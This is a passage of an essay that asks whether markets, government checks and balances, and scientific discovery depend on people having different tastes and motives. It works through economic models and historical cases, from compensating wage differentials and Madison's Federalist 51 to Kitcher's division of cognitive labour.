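*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) describes a simple case in which some jobs are clean and others dirty. All workers are equally good at both, but they differ in how much extra pay they would need to accept a dirty job. Everyone in a dirty job gets the same premium, which rises until enough people apply. The premium therefore equals the extra pay needed by the last person to accept, and workers who mind dirty jobs less get more than they needed.

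Suppose three of six people must do a dirty job. If each would need 60 to accept, the total burden is 180. If they would need 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110, the average is still 60, but the three who mind least can take the jobs for a burden of 90. The gain shrinks as the number of dirty jobs rises:

| Dirty jobs | Burden, same tastes | Burden, mixed tastes | Premium per job, same tastes | Lowest premium per job, mixed tastes |
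|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 300 | 250 | 60 | 90 |
| 6 | 360 | 360 | 60 | 110 |

With five jobs, variety among workers lowers the total burden by 50 but raises the wage bill by 150, because employers pay five premiums of 90, or 450, instead of the 300 a uniform workforce would cost. The workers' premiums exceed their burden by 200, and most of that surplus goes to those who mind the work least.

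Williams also gives the general result for tastes that follow a bell curve. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the extra pay people need, the average among those who take dirty jobs is below the average for all workers by

*σ × φ(a) / Φ(a)*

Here *a* is the number of standard deviations by which the premium exceeds the average, *φ(a)* is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and *Φ(a)* is the share of workers who accept. If half the workers are needed, the saving is about 0.8*σ* per job. If five-sixths are needed, it is about 0.3*σ*. If everyone has the same tastes, the saving is zero, but the jobs still get filled.

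Variety does less well on the replacement test. Three copies of the person who needs only 10 could do three dirty jobs for a total burden of 30, rather than 90. The mixture helps only because it includes people who don't mind dirt.

Variety does pass the test if jobs are unpleasant in different ways and no one is comfortable with all of them. Suppose there are three night jobs and three noisy ones. Night owls would need 10 in compensation to work at night and 100 to put up with noise, while heavy sleepers would need the reverse. Three of each could fill the jobs for a total of 60, but six people of the same type would need 330.

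Employers may also be able to make the job less dirty. If that cost 55 per job, a firm whose workers all needed 60 would clean up all three jobs for 165, and variety would save 75 rather than 90.

Evidence that wages compensate people for bad working conditions is weaker than one might expect. According to Williams, Robert Lucas (1977) combined American data on hourly earnings with descriptions of more than 14,000 jobs. Repetitive work seemed to pay extra, but physically demanding work generally paid less. Charles Brown reviewed such studies in 1980 and found some clear support for the theory, but also "an uncomfortable number of exceptions".

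One likely reason is that the studies fail to measure ability. Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012) quotes Rosen's explanation that people who can earn more "spend" some of it on pleasanter work, so the worst jobs often have the lowest pay. This could hide a real premium, but it also casts doubt on the idea that people who accept dirty work have unusual tastes. Robinson (1988) notes that in formal models of hazardous work, workers sort themselves by skill and wealth. Someone who accepts a dangerous job for an extra 10 may dislike danger as much as anyone but need the money more.

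Pay gaps can have other causes. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found that American doctors earned about 32% more than dentists, although the two professions needed similar training and four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools. They attributed the gap mostly to limits on entry to medicine. Differences in taste also don't guarantee that a free labour market works well. In a model by the economists Lang and Majumdar, restrictions such as rules on working conditions can make everyone better off when workers' preferences differ.

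### Work that people care about

Some people want a particular job because they believe in it. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models schools, hospitals and charities whose staff care about a "mission", such as a style of teaching. In the model, an employee chooses how hard to work, the employer can't observe this effort, and more effort makes success more likely.

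Let *π* be the value of success to the employer and *θ* its value to the employee, apart from any pay. If the employee has no good alternative job and cares less about success than the employer does, the employer's best bonus is *(π − θ)/2*. The chance of success is then *(π + θ)/2*. Suppose success is worth 0.5 to a head teacher. A teacher who shares the school's philosophy might value it at 0.3, so the bonus is 0.1 and the chance of success is 40%. A teacher who prefers another approach might value it at only 0.1, which raises the bonus to 0.2 and lowers the chance of success to 30%.

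Besley and Ghatak conclude that diverse missions can raise productivity. Suppose half the teachers and heads favour religious schooling and half favour secular schooling, and the government imposes a compromise on everyone. If it instead lets each school choose, teachers can move to schools that suit them, and effort rises in both kinds of school.

But if all the teachers and heads agreed, one national curriculum would suit everybody. In the example, a variety of schools is a good way to accommodate people who already disagree, but that is not a reason to want them to disagree. In the model, each school works better when the people in it want the same thing.

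The case for variety is stronger when society needs different kinds of work. If nobody cares equally about teaching children and defending the country, it helps to have some people who care about teaching and others who care about defense. Even then, different tastes aren't strictly necessary, because higher pay can attract people who are indifferent to the work. But that would cost more and, in this model, those people would often put in less effort.

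The model fits the finding, which Besley and Ghatak cite, that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do. It also implies that a head may sensibly reject a reform that would raise the value of success to the head by 0.1 but lower its value to the teachers by 0.15, since the combined value would fall and the teachers would try less hard. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this could be why public bodies often resist change. They also warn that schools with very different missions could leave a society fragmented.

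### Who takes the risks?

The economist Frank Knight thought that firms depend on a difference in temperament. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he argued that with perfect knowledge, managers would be routine workers, because nobody would need to exercise judgment. In reality, no one can calculate the odds that a new business will succeed, so confident people start firms, promise cautious people a fixed wage, and keep whatever is left over. Knight argued that the people who bear this uncertainty also control the business, since they will want a say in how the income they guarantee is earned.

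Identical people could fill the roles of both owner and employee, even though the arrangement seems to need both bold and timid people. If too many of them started firms, workers would become scarce and wages would rise until employment was as attractive as ownership. Pay can therefore divide people between the two roles, as it can with dirty jobs. A mixture of people makes uncertainty less of a burden overall, because those who mind it least bear most of it.

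Companies can also spread risk thinly enough for cautious people to accept it. Suppose a venture costs £100,000 and has an even chance of returning £250,000 or nothing. The expected profit is £25,000, but a careful person with £100,000 in savings might well refuse. A thousand equally careful people might each put in £100. Limited liability makes this easier because shareholders can lose only what they invested, even if the company collapses with large debts. Creditors bear the rest of the loss, so some of the shareholders' apparent willingness to take risks comes from passing risk to others.

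When investors pool their money, someone still has to choose the venture. Knight described the corporation as combining "diffused ownership with concentrated control", so managers may gamble with money that isn't theirs. An owner with her own savings at stake has more reason to be careful. Copies of one investor would also tend to back the same bad ventures, and similar AI systems pose the same danger. But this is mainly a reason to want investors who judge independently, which they can do even if they are all equally bold.

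### Identical people with different jobs

The strongest argument that markets and jobs don't need varied people is that identical people also gain from specialising. Suppose two people with the same skills and tastes both want bread and candles, and each has 8 hours to work. Setting up to make either good takes 2 hours, and each unit then takes 1 hour.

Suppose two people with the same skills and preferences each have 8 hours to make bread and candles. Setting up takes 2 hours for each product, and each loaf or candle then takes 1 hour. Working alone, each person spends 4 hours setting up and has time to make two loaves and two candles. If one makes only bread and the other only candles, each sets up once and makes 6 units. They can then trade so that each has three loaves and three candles, 50% more than before. This gain doesn't depend on any difference between them, so they could decide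 who makes what by tossing a coin.

The gain grows with the number of goods. If each person wanted four goods, someone working alone would spend all 8 hours setting up and make nothing. Four identical people who specialised would each get one and a half units of every good. The institution here does depend on differences, but they are differences in behaviour that people choose because they want the same things.

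In the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (published by Teaching American History as *Of the Division of Labor*), Adam Smith observed that farm workers can't specialise in one task all year because the tasks change with the seasons. He thought this might be why farming improved more slowly than manufacturing.

Mandeville also understood the advantages of specialising. In the second part of the *Fable* (1729), quoted in an editor's note at AdamSmithWorks, one of his characters explains that people at peace soon learn to divide their work. If one makes bows while others find food or build huts, each craft improves faster than if everyone does everything. Specialisation explains much prosperity without appealing to fraud or vanity.

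Smith also suggested that work creates many of the differences between workers. He thought a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until they were six or eight years old, and that their talents became more different after they took up different occupations. He did allow for some differences at the start, since his example of a tribe begins with a man who is already unusually good at making bows. But he thought exchange made small differences larger and let people benefit from each other's talents, whereas a greyhound gains nothing from a mastiff's strength because dogs can't trade.

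Smith had no data, and he probably underestimated inborn differences. Evidence that surroundings shape personality only partly supports him. Still, his suggestion means that the result of the replacement test may depend on whether we replace adults or babies. A city whose adults were replaced with copies of one porter would lose its surgeons' training and its shoemakers' skill, but if we replaced its babies with copies of one baby, much of that variety might develop again as they grew up.

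Inborn differences in talent can help even when tastes are identical. *Diversity and Trade* (Grossman and Maggi, 2000) compares countries with similar total resources but a different spread of talent. In its model, the country with more varied talent exports goods for which individual success matters most, and the country with more uniform talent exports goods whose tasks depend closely on each other.

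Suppose a design team does as well as its better member. Two people with a talent of 5 achieve 5, while an 8 and a 2 achieve 8. But if an assembly team does only as well as its weaker member, a country with varied talent does best by pairing 8s with 8s and 2s with 2s. Its teams then average 5, the same as in a country where everyone is a 5. So varied talent gives a country an advantage in design but not in assembly.

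### Which differences do markets need?

Different tastes are close to essential only for trade between people who already own the same goods. They also help fill jobs that are unpleasant in different ways, staff organisations with different missions, and decide who bears risk. In those cases, markets can still work with similar people if pay rises or the jobs change, and the loss depends on how expensive those changes are.

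Most trade doesn't require people to have different preferences. A baker and a candlemaker can trade because they do different work, and a saver can lend to a house buyer because they are at different stages of life.

Variety in what people want also raises production costs. Each new style of shoe needs its own design and moulds, so a factory can make shoes more cheaply if all its customers like the same style. People with different tastes benefit from having a choice of shoes, but a town where everyone liked the same style would not need that choice.

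## Do checks and balances need people with opposed aims?

Checks and balances work only if some people in a government are willing to say no to others. The best-known defence of checks and balances assumes that these people have much the same character, rather than differing as a bold president and a cautious senate would.

### Madison's ambitious officials

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed American constitution, which divides power between a legislature, an executive and courts. He thought that written limits alone would not keep these branches apart. His alternative has four steps:

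1. Each branch needs "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on them for their pay.
2. The people in each branch need legal powers to resist the others, such as a president's veto.
3. They also need a personal motive to use those powers. If a senator's importance depends on the Senate's, a president who takes power from the Senate also takes it from the senator.
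4. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so the constitution should split it into two houses, elected in different ways, and strengthen the executive.

Madison made a partial exception for judges. They need special qualifications, and a job for life soon frees them from whoever appointed them.

This mechanism does not require officials to differ in character. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," so he was relying on people in different offices having the same motive. If a president and a senator swapped jobs, we would expect them to swap arguments too. In 2007 Barack Obama, then a senator, said that a president could not order an attack without Congress's approval except to stop an actual or imminent threat. In 2011, as president, he ordered air strikes on Libya without that approval.

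Madison's mechanism therefore passes the replacement test without any variety. A government staffed by copies of one ambitious politician would have the conflict he wanted, whereas copies of someone meek would give way to each other. He also presented the mechanism as a second-best solution. Rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives", and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. (This may go too far, because well-meaning legislators still draft bad laws, and a second house can catch some of their mistakes. But the second house doesn't need to be a rival to do that.)

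Madison did rely on differences between people in a separate argument about citizens. He feared that a majority with a common interest would oppress everyone else, and he thought a large republic would contain too many interests and religious sects for such a majority to form easily. If one sect has 60% of the population and another has 40%, the larger can outlaw the smaller on its own. If there are ten equal sects, six would have to cooperate to form a persecuting majority, and each would have to worry about being the next victim.

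This is a good argument for having many groups rather than two, given that people differ, as Madison assumed. But if everyone belonged to the same sect, there would be no religious minority to persecute, so the variety protects people from a danger that exists only because they differ.

### When loyalty to a party comes first

In their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed the third step of Madison's mechanism. According to NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes holds that competition between parties drives government more than competition between branches does. A senator's career may depend much more on the party's success than on the Senate's power. If so, an ambitious senator will help a president of the same party, even if that weakens the Senate.

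If this is right, we would expect Congress to resist presidents mainly when the opposing party controls Congress. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) discusses "situational constitutionalists", members of Congress whose willingness to defend its powers depends on who is president. The objection is weaker when party discipline is loose, because senators are then freer to defend the Senate. Pildes (2010) wrote in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* that the two American parties had not been so far apart since the late nineteenth century.

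Opposed aims matter more in this objection than they did for Madison. But people don't need different characters to have opposed aims, since two parties full of similar people will still fight over the same offices. The problem the objection raises is that officials' ambitions are no longer tied to their own branch of government, not that ambition is too weak to check power.

One remedy is to elect people who care more about the institution. Balkinization (2006) quotes the columnist David Broder's call for members who are "committed to Congress as an institution". Rules can serve some of the same purpose. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can require it to set up a committee of inquiry, so an opposition can investigate a government that has a majority. Such a rule seems more reliable than waiting for better candidates, because almost every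 opposition party already wants to embarrass the government.

### Paying someone to argue each side

Economists have built models in which opposition or bias improves an organisation, and Madison's remark about angels suggests two questions about them. Would the benefit remain if everyone were unselfish, meaning that they ranked outcomes as the public does and gave no special weight to their own effort? Would it remain if they could commit themselves in advance to act in a certain way?

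*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation that wants the truth might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Suppose a town may raise the speed limit on a road, lower it or leave it alone. In the model, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes it, the town can't verify how hard anyone works or write a contract that pays for evidence. It can pay only according to its final decision. Evidence on both sides cancels out, so the town leaves the limit alone, just as it would if nobody had found anything.

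Suppose looking for evidence on one side takes effort worth 3 and succeeds a quarter of the time. The town could hire two advocates and promise each a bonus if the decision goes her way. Each wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 3/16 of the time. A bonus of 16 therefore just covers her effort on average, and the town pays an average of 6 in total.

Now suppose the town hires one investigator and offers her 16 if it changes the limit in either direction. Searching both sides would earn her 6 on average and cost her 6. Searching one side would earn her 4 on average and cost her 3, so she would search only one. To get her to search both sides, the town has to raise the bonus to 24, which costs it 9 on average.

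More generally, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, each advocate needs a bonus of *K/[x(1 − x)]*, while a single investigator needs *K/[x(1 − 2x)]*. If *x* is one half or more, no bonus is big enough for the single investigator, because the second search is at least as likely to cancel a case for change as to create one.

The advocates' opposed aims come entirely from their bonuses, so the same person could take either side, as English barristers do. The benefit of using opposed advocates disappears if a single investigator is unselfish, because she would search both sides whenever the information was worth the effort. It also disappears if she can commit herself to searching both sides. Few organisations can count on either condition, so opposed advocates are still useful in practice as a second-best arrangement.

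The result does not depend only on the restriction that pay is tied to decisions. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, also considered contracts that reward the information provided, and argued that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. But advocacy also has drawbacks. Beniers and his co-authors point out that if one side finds evidence early, the other can hope only for a draw and may stop looking. Paying for a draw keeps the second side working, but it also means advocates sometimes earn money for doing nothing. They suggest having the two sides search in turn, as when spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns is cheaper but takes longer.

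Differences of opinion can help even when people want the same thing. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), an adviser and a decision-maker have the same preferences but start with different beliefs. An adviser who thinks the decision-maker is mistaken has more reason to collect evidence, because he expects it to change her mind. He also has more reason to hide evidence that he thinks might mislead her. She still benefits from some disagreement, but would benefit more if he could commit to telling her everything.

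### Officials who take sides

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that public officials should often be biased for or against the people they deal with, whom he calls clients.

Police officers and social workers rarely earn more for handling a case well, so they need another reason to be careful. In Prendergast's model, that reason is how they feel about their clients. A doctor who likes her patients will work hard on a diagnosis, because patients want heart surgery only if they need it. A police officer who dislikes suspects will investigate properly, but one who likes them has less reason to be careful, because guilty suspects gain from a sloppy investigation.

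The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives an exact condition. Let *β₁* be what a deserving client gains from a correct decision, and *β₀* what an undeserving client gains from one. The second number is negative if the undeserving client would rather have the mistake. Let *ρ₁* and *ρ₀* be the chances that someone corrects a mistake about each kind of client. The agency should hire the most sympathetic official if

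*β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀)*

is positive, and the most hostile if it is negative. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Decision | *β₁* | *β₀* | *ρ₁* | *ρ₀* | Total | Better official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 10 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 13.5 | Sympathetic |
| Welfare payment, complaints useless | 10 | −6 | 10% | 10% | 3.6 | Sympathetic |
| Welfare payment, complaints effective | 10 | −6 | 60% | 10% | −1.4 | Hostile |
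| Traffic fine, complaints effective | 10 | −10 | 60% | 10% | −5 | Hostile |

Complaints matter because they correct wrongful refusals of payment but not wrongful payments, which recipients don't report. When clients can get wrongful refusals reversed, they gain less from having a careful official, so sympathy for them gives the official less reason to be careful.

This is a better argument for varied dispositions than Madison's, because different agencies need different people. If every official were a copy of one kind-hearted social worker, the welfare office might run well but the police force might run badly. But the model assumes that officials cannot misreport what they find. If a hostile officer can invent evidence, her hostility gives her a reason to, and the case for hiring her looks much weaker.

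Recruitment is another difficulty because, according to the model, an agency that can't see applicants' motives may attract both the people it most wants and the people it least wants. For example, someone who strongly opposes a strict immigration policy might accept low pay at the immigration service to obstruct that policy. Higher pay makes existing staff work harder, but it also attracts applicants who only want the money.

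The draft cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while only 9% gave similar importance to taxpayers or the general public. It also cites field studies that describe police officers as suspicious and unsympathetic to suspects. This fits the model, but the job may have made officers suspicious, just as arguing a side quickly changed law students' predictions. The studies don't show that suspicious officers investigate better.

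Biased officials would lose their advantage if officials were unselfish, because people who cared enough about correct decisions would work carefully without liking or disliking anyone. Officials who could commit themselves to careful work would not need bias either.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than the society does. The problem he addressed does not involve selfishness.

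Once people have agreed wages in the expectation of low inflation, a well-meaning central banker is tempted to create more inflation than they expected, because this raises employment for a while. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation, and employment is no higher on average.

A simplified version of the model makes the trade-off clear. Let *π* be inflation, *πᵉ* the inflation people expect, and *z* a random shock with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Employment, measured from its normal level, is

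*n = π − πᵉ + z*

Society wants employment 2 above normal and inflation at zero, so its loss is *(n − 2)² + π²*. The banker instead minimises *(n − 2)² + wπ²*, where *w* is the weight she puts on inflation. Average inflation settles at *2/w*, because there she no longer gains from surprising people.

| Banker | Average inflation | Variance of employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
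| Shares society's weight (*w* = 1) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Dislikes inflation more (*w* = 3) | 0.67 | 2.25 | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Shares society's weight, but the best rule binds her | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A central banker who is stricter about inflation than the public does better than one who shares the public's preferences. But one who cares only about inflation does worse than the moderately strict banker, because he won't cushion employment against shocks. Rogoff likewise found that the ideal central banker places more weight on inflation than society does, but not infinite weight.

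The first banker in the table already wants exactly what society wants, so making her more unselfish wouldn't help. Rogoff's result therefore holds even when agents are unselfish, but not when they can commit to a rule, because the best outcome comes from a banker with ordinary preferences who follows one. Michael Woodford, an economist who studied why central banks change interest rates gradually, similarly treated giving a central bank a different goal from society's and binding it to a rule as two ways to get the behaviour he wanted.

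A good rule for a central bank is hard to write if the bank knows things about the economy that nobody else can check. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) concluded in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* that in this case the law should cap inflation and otherwise let the bank use its judgment.

The terms of the job can also give a central banker who doesn't hate inflation a reason to keep it low. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law made the governor responsible for an agreed inflation target and allowed the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly. The temptation may be weaker than the model assumes, too. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that central bankers can simply decide not to aim for unsustainably high employment.

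### Subordinates who drag their feet

People with no formal power to block a decision can still influence it by carrying it out badly. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005 draft; final version published 2009) models an informed manager who chooses a project and a less informed subordinate who carries it out.

Suppose a hospital director must choose between two computer systems. She has read a confidential report on them but also has a favourite supplier. If the technicians like the same supplier, they will work hard on its system whatever the report recommends, so she can ignore the report. If they prefer the other supplier, they will work hard on her favourite only if they believe the evidence supports it. She then has a reason to follow the report, since a half-hearted installation may fail. The technicians also have more reason to trust her choice, because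 they know that ignoring the evidence would be risky for her.

Unlike Madison's mechanism, this one does need people who want different things. If the technicians were copies of the director, they would share her favourite and put no pressure on her. But people usually work less hard on projects they dislike, even when the project is the right one, so too much disagreement could leave the hospital with no working system.

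An unselfish director would follow the report anyway, and a selfish one could commit herself to following it by publishing it in advance. In either case the reluctant technicians would only slow things down. They might still catch an honest mistake if they knew something she didn't, but so could members of a team with a single goal.

### Can someone just play the dissenter?

If the benefits of opposition come from the role, an organisation could get them by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose task is to argue against whatever the group favours. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the position she had to argue and that another disagreed with it. They did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter led people to find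 more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

The advocate who agreed with her assigned position is the most informative case, because her opinion was real. Her weaker effect presumably came from having been told to argue. Others may have found it easier to dismiss her, or to treat listening to her as a formality.

Later experiments had similar results, though they measured different things. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start, others had a member who really disagreed, and some of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

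Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used the same four kinds of group to study how people allocate money over a series of decisions. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep backing a losing option. So a devil's advocate can help even when there is real disagreement, perhaps by making it easier for people who already disagree to speak up.

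These experiments test opinions rather than dispositions. Someone may sincerely oppose one plan without being a contrary person, so an organisation could get real dissent by asking people what they think before the boss speaks. The results also don't contradict the evidence from barristers, because barristers prepare for days or weeks and want to win, while a devil's advocate in a laboratory has little time and nothing at stake. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, recommends spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it, and describes this as close to authentic dissent.

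### Who will carry out the order?

Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, and any of those people might refuse. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume pointed out that a tyrant could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards by their opinion. (This limit would weaken if a ruler could give the guards' work to obedient AI systems.)

How far a refusal spreads may depend on differences between people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. The same reasoning applies to soldiers. Suppose an officer orders 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each soldier has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before he will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and up to 99, the first soldier refuses on his own, the second follows him, and eventually all 100 refuse.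 If every soldier has a threshold of 50, which is almost the same average, nobody refuses.

The benefit of this mixture is fragile, however. If the soldier with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one soldier would refuse. A hundred identical soldiers who would each refuse alone would be safer than the mixture. The spread of refusals is also not always good, since the same process could lead soldiers to refuse orders to protect a minority from a mob.

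*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a massacre by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men in occupied Poland. In July 1942 its commander ordered it to round up the Jews of Józefów, send the able-bodied men to a labour camp, and shoot everyone else. He offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen men stepped forward. Others asked to stop after they had begun shooting, or slipped away. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it in one of these ways, while the rest killed about 1,500 people.

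So the men had different thresholds, but individual refusals didn't lead to a general refusal. Enough willing men remained to replace those who dropped out. Browning also noted that men who refused usually said they were too weak rather than that the killing was wrong, which gave the others little reason to question what they were doing. His evidence comes mainly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had strong reasons to lie about themselves, so the percentages are rough.

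Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that open refusal spreads. In one standard version, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 of 40 obeyed up to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. The volunteers could walk out of a laboratory far more easily than most soldiers can disobey an officer, so the effect may not be the same size in an army.

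A refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. The public reaction was so strong that Nixon soon agreed to hand over tapes he had withheld and accepted a new prosecutor.

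Richardson and Ruckelshaus were Republicans whom Nixon had appointed, so party rivalry can't explain their refusal. They may have been unusually principled, but both had also promised senators that they would protect the investigation's independence, and Bork had not.

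## Does discovery need people with mixed motives and stubborn beliefs?

A scientist who clings to an unpopular theory may be unreasonable and still be useful, because a research community that abandons an idea too early may never learn that it was right. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in his essay *The Essential Tension* (1959) that research requires both respect for tradition and a willingness to break with it. He added that the community must have both traits at once, rather than each scientist.

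In a 1977 essay, Kuhn argued that differences in judgment help provide this mixture. Scientists agree that theories should be accurate, simple and fruitful, but some care more about simplicity and others more about accuracy. If they all applied one formula, they would all change theories at the same time, and nobody would develop a new theory before the evidence favoured it.

Kuhn thought science benefits from a spread of dispositions, but he also thought a mature science usually makes progress within a single shared framework. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) contrasts this with Imre Lakatos's view that rival research programmes should always compete. Which approach works better presumably depends on the problem, and a simple model shows how.

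### Ten scientists and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method, and they still haven't found the structure.

In one version of his model, method *i* succeeds with probability

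*p_i(1 − e^(−kn))*

when *n* people use it. Here *p_i* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before.

Suppose there are 10 scientists, with *p₁* = 0.5, *p₂* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)), or about 0.50. If five people use each method, it is (0.5 + 0.4) × (1 − e^(−2.5)), or about 0.83. The two chances simply add up because Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the methods never both succeed. (If they succeeded independently of each other, an even split would still be best, with a chance of about 0.66.)

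In general, with *N* scientists, the best number to put on the better method is

*n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k*

which is 5.2 in this example. Dividing the community is worthwhile whenever *kN* is larger than *ln p₁ − ln p₂*. This is more likely if there are many scientists, if extra people help quickly, or if the methods are almost equally promising. A small community with one clearly better method should concentrate on it, as Kuhn's account of normal research would suggest.

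Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. Each person's chance is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it:

| On better method / other method | Chance of success | Prize chance for each person on better method | Prize chance for each person on other method |
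|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 50% | 5.0% | – |
| 7 / 3 | 80% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| 6 / 4 | 82% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| 5 / 5 | 83% | 9.2% | 7.3% |

The prize-seekers settle with six on the better method and four on the worse, because no one can then improve their chance by switching. Someone who left the better method would become one of five on the worse method, and her chance would fall from 7.9% to 7.3%. Someone who switched the other way would become one of seven, and his chance would fall from 8.6% to 6.9%. At five and five, anyone on the worse method could raise their chance from 7.3% to 7.9% by switching. If all ten start on the better method, the first to leave raises her chance from 5% to about 16%.

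So a community that wants fame does almost as well as possible, and much better than the chemists who all chose X-rays. Kitcher concluded that the desire for fame and fortune, which people usually think interferes with science, might help it.

But the prize-seekers all have the same motive. Ten copies of one ambitious chemist would divide themselves between the methods in this way, much as identical workers divide bread-making and candle-making. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), which reviews this model and several others, attributes many of the benefits to differences between agents. That is true of some of the models, but in this one people differ only in what they do.

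The model also doesn't show that selfish scientists do better than unselfish ones. The chemists who all chose X-rays were high-minded, but each wanted to use the best method personally, whatever the others were doing. Kitcher describes "altruistically rational" scientists, who will work on an approach they think is worse if that helps the community find the answer. Ten such scientists could draw lots to split 5 and 5. Even if they couldn't communicate and each tossed a coin, their average chance of success would be 80%, which is close to what the prize-seekers achieve.

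Kitcher doubted that real people are so altruistic, and he asked how well imperfect people could do. He therefore defends ambition as a second-best option. His argument shows that discovery needs varied behaviour, and that ambition is one way to get it.

Other things can also spread scientists across different methods. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists often disagree about which method is most promising, which may be enough to spread them out even if they care only about the truth. Viola also argues that universities and funders influence the split when they decide whom to train and hire, and that this matters because scientists find it hard to change methods later.

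### When nobody wants to leave first

The prize works less well if a method needs several people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher considered this case too, with a chance of success that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

*p_i(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(kN)²*

This applies until *n* reaches *kN*, after which the chance stays at *p_i*. Suppose *p₁* and *p₂* are still 0.5 and 0.4, but *k* is now 0.4, so 40% of the community is enough to develop either method fully.

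If all 10 scientists work on the better method, each has a 5% chance of winning the prize. A scientist who switches to the other method alone has a 6.25% chance. Others then follow her until the community is split 6 and 4, when the chance of success is 90%.

When 100 scientists work on the better method, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A scientist who switched to the other method alone would have a chance of only about 0.07%, because one person can achieve very little on a method that needs 40. So nobody switches, the chance of success stays at 50%, and this large community of ambitious scientists ends up with the same bad result as a high-minded one.

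Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together. In this example, a group of eight is large enough for each member to gain by moving, and other people then have a reason to join them. The head of a laboratory can form such a group if she can take her students with her. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can make science more flexible. The benefit comes from the head's authority, so the example doesn't require her to be unusually bold. A funder could achieve the same result by paying for eight posts, and unselfish scientists could agree to move as a group.

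### Rewards for coming first

Scientists usually give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This "priority rule" seems unfair to someone who finishes a week later after years of equally good work. Michael Strevens defended it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of directing effort to where it benefits society most.

He starts from the fact that a discovery is usually worth little the second time. Suppose a fast team has a 50% chance of solving a problem and a slow team has an independent 40% chance. If the fast team always finishes first when it succeeds, the slow team contributes only when it succeeds and the fast team fails, which happens 20% of the time. If society rewarded every correct answer, the slow team would expect a reward 40% of the time, and too many people would join it. Under the priority rule, it expects a reward 20% of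 the time, which matches its contribution.

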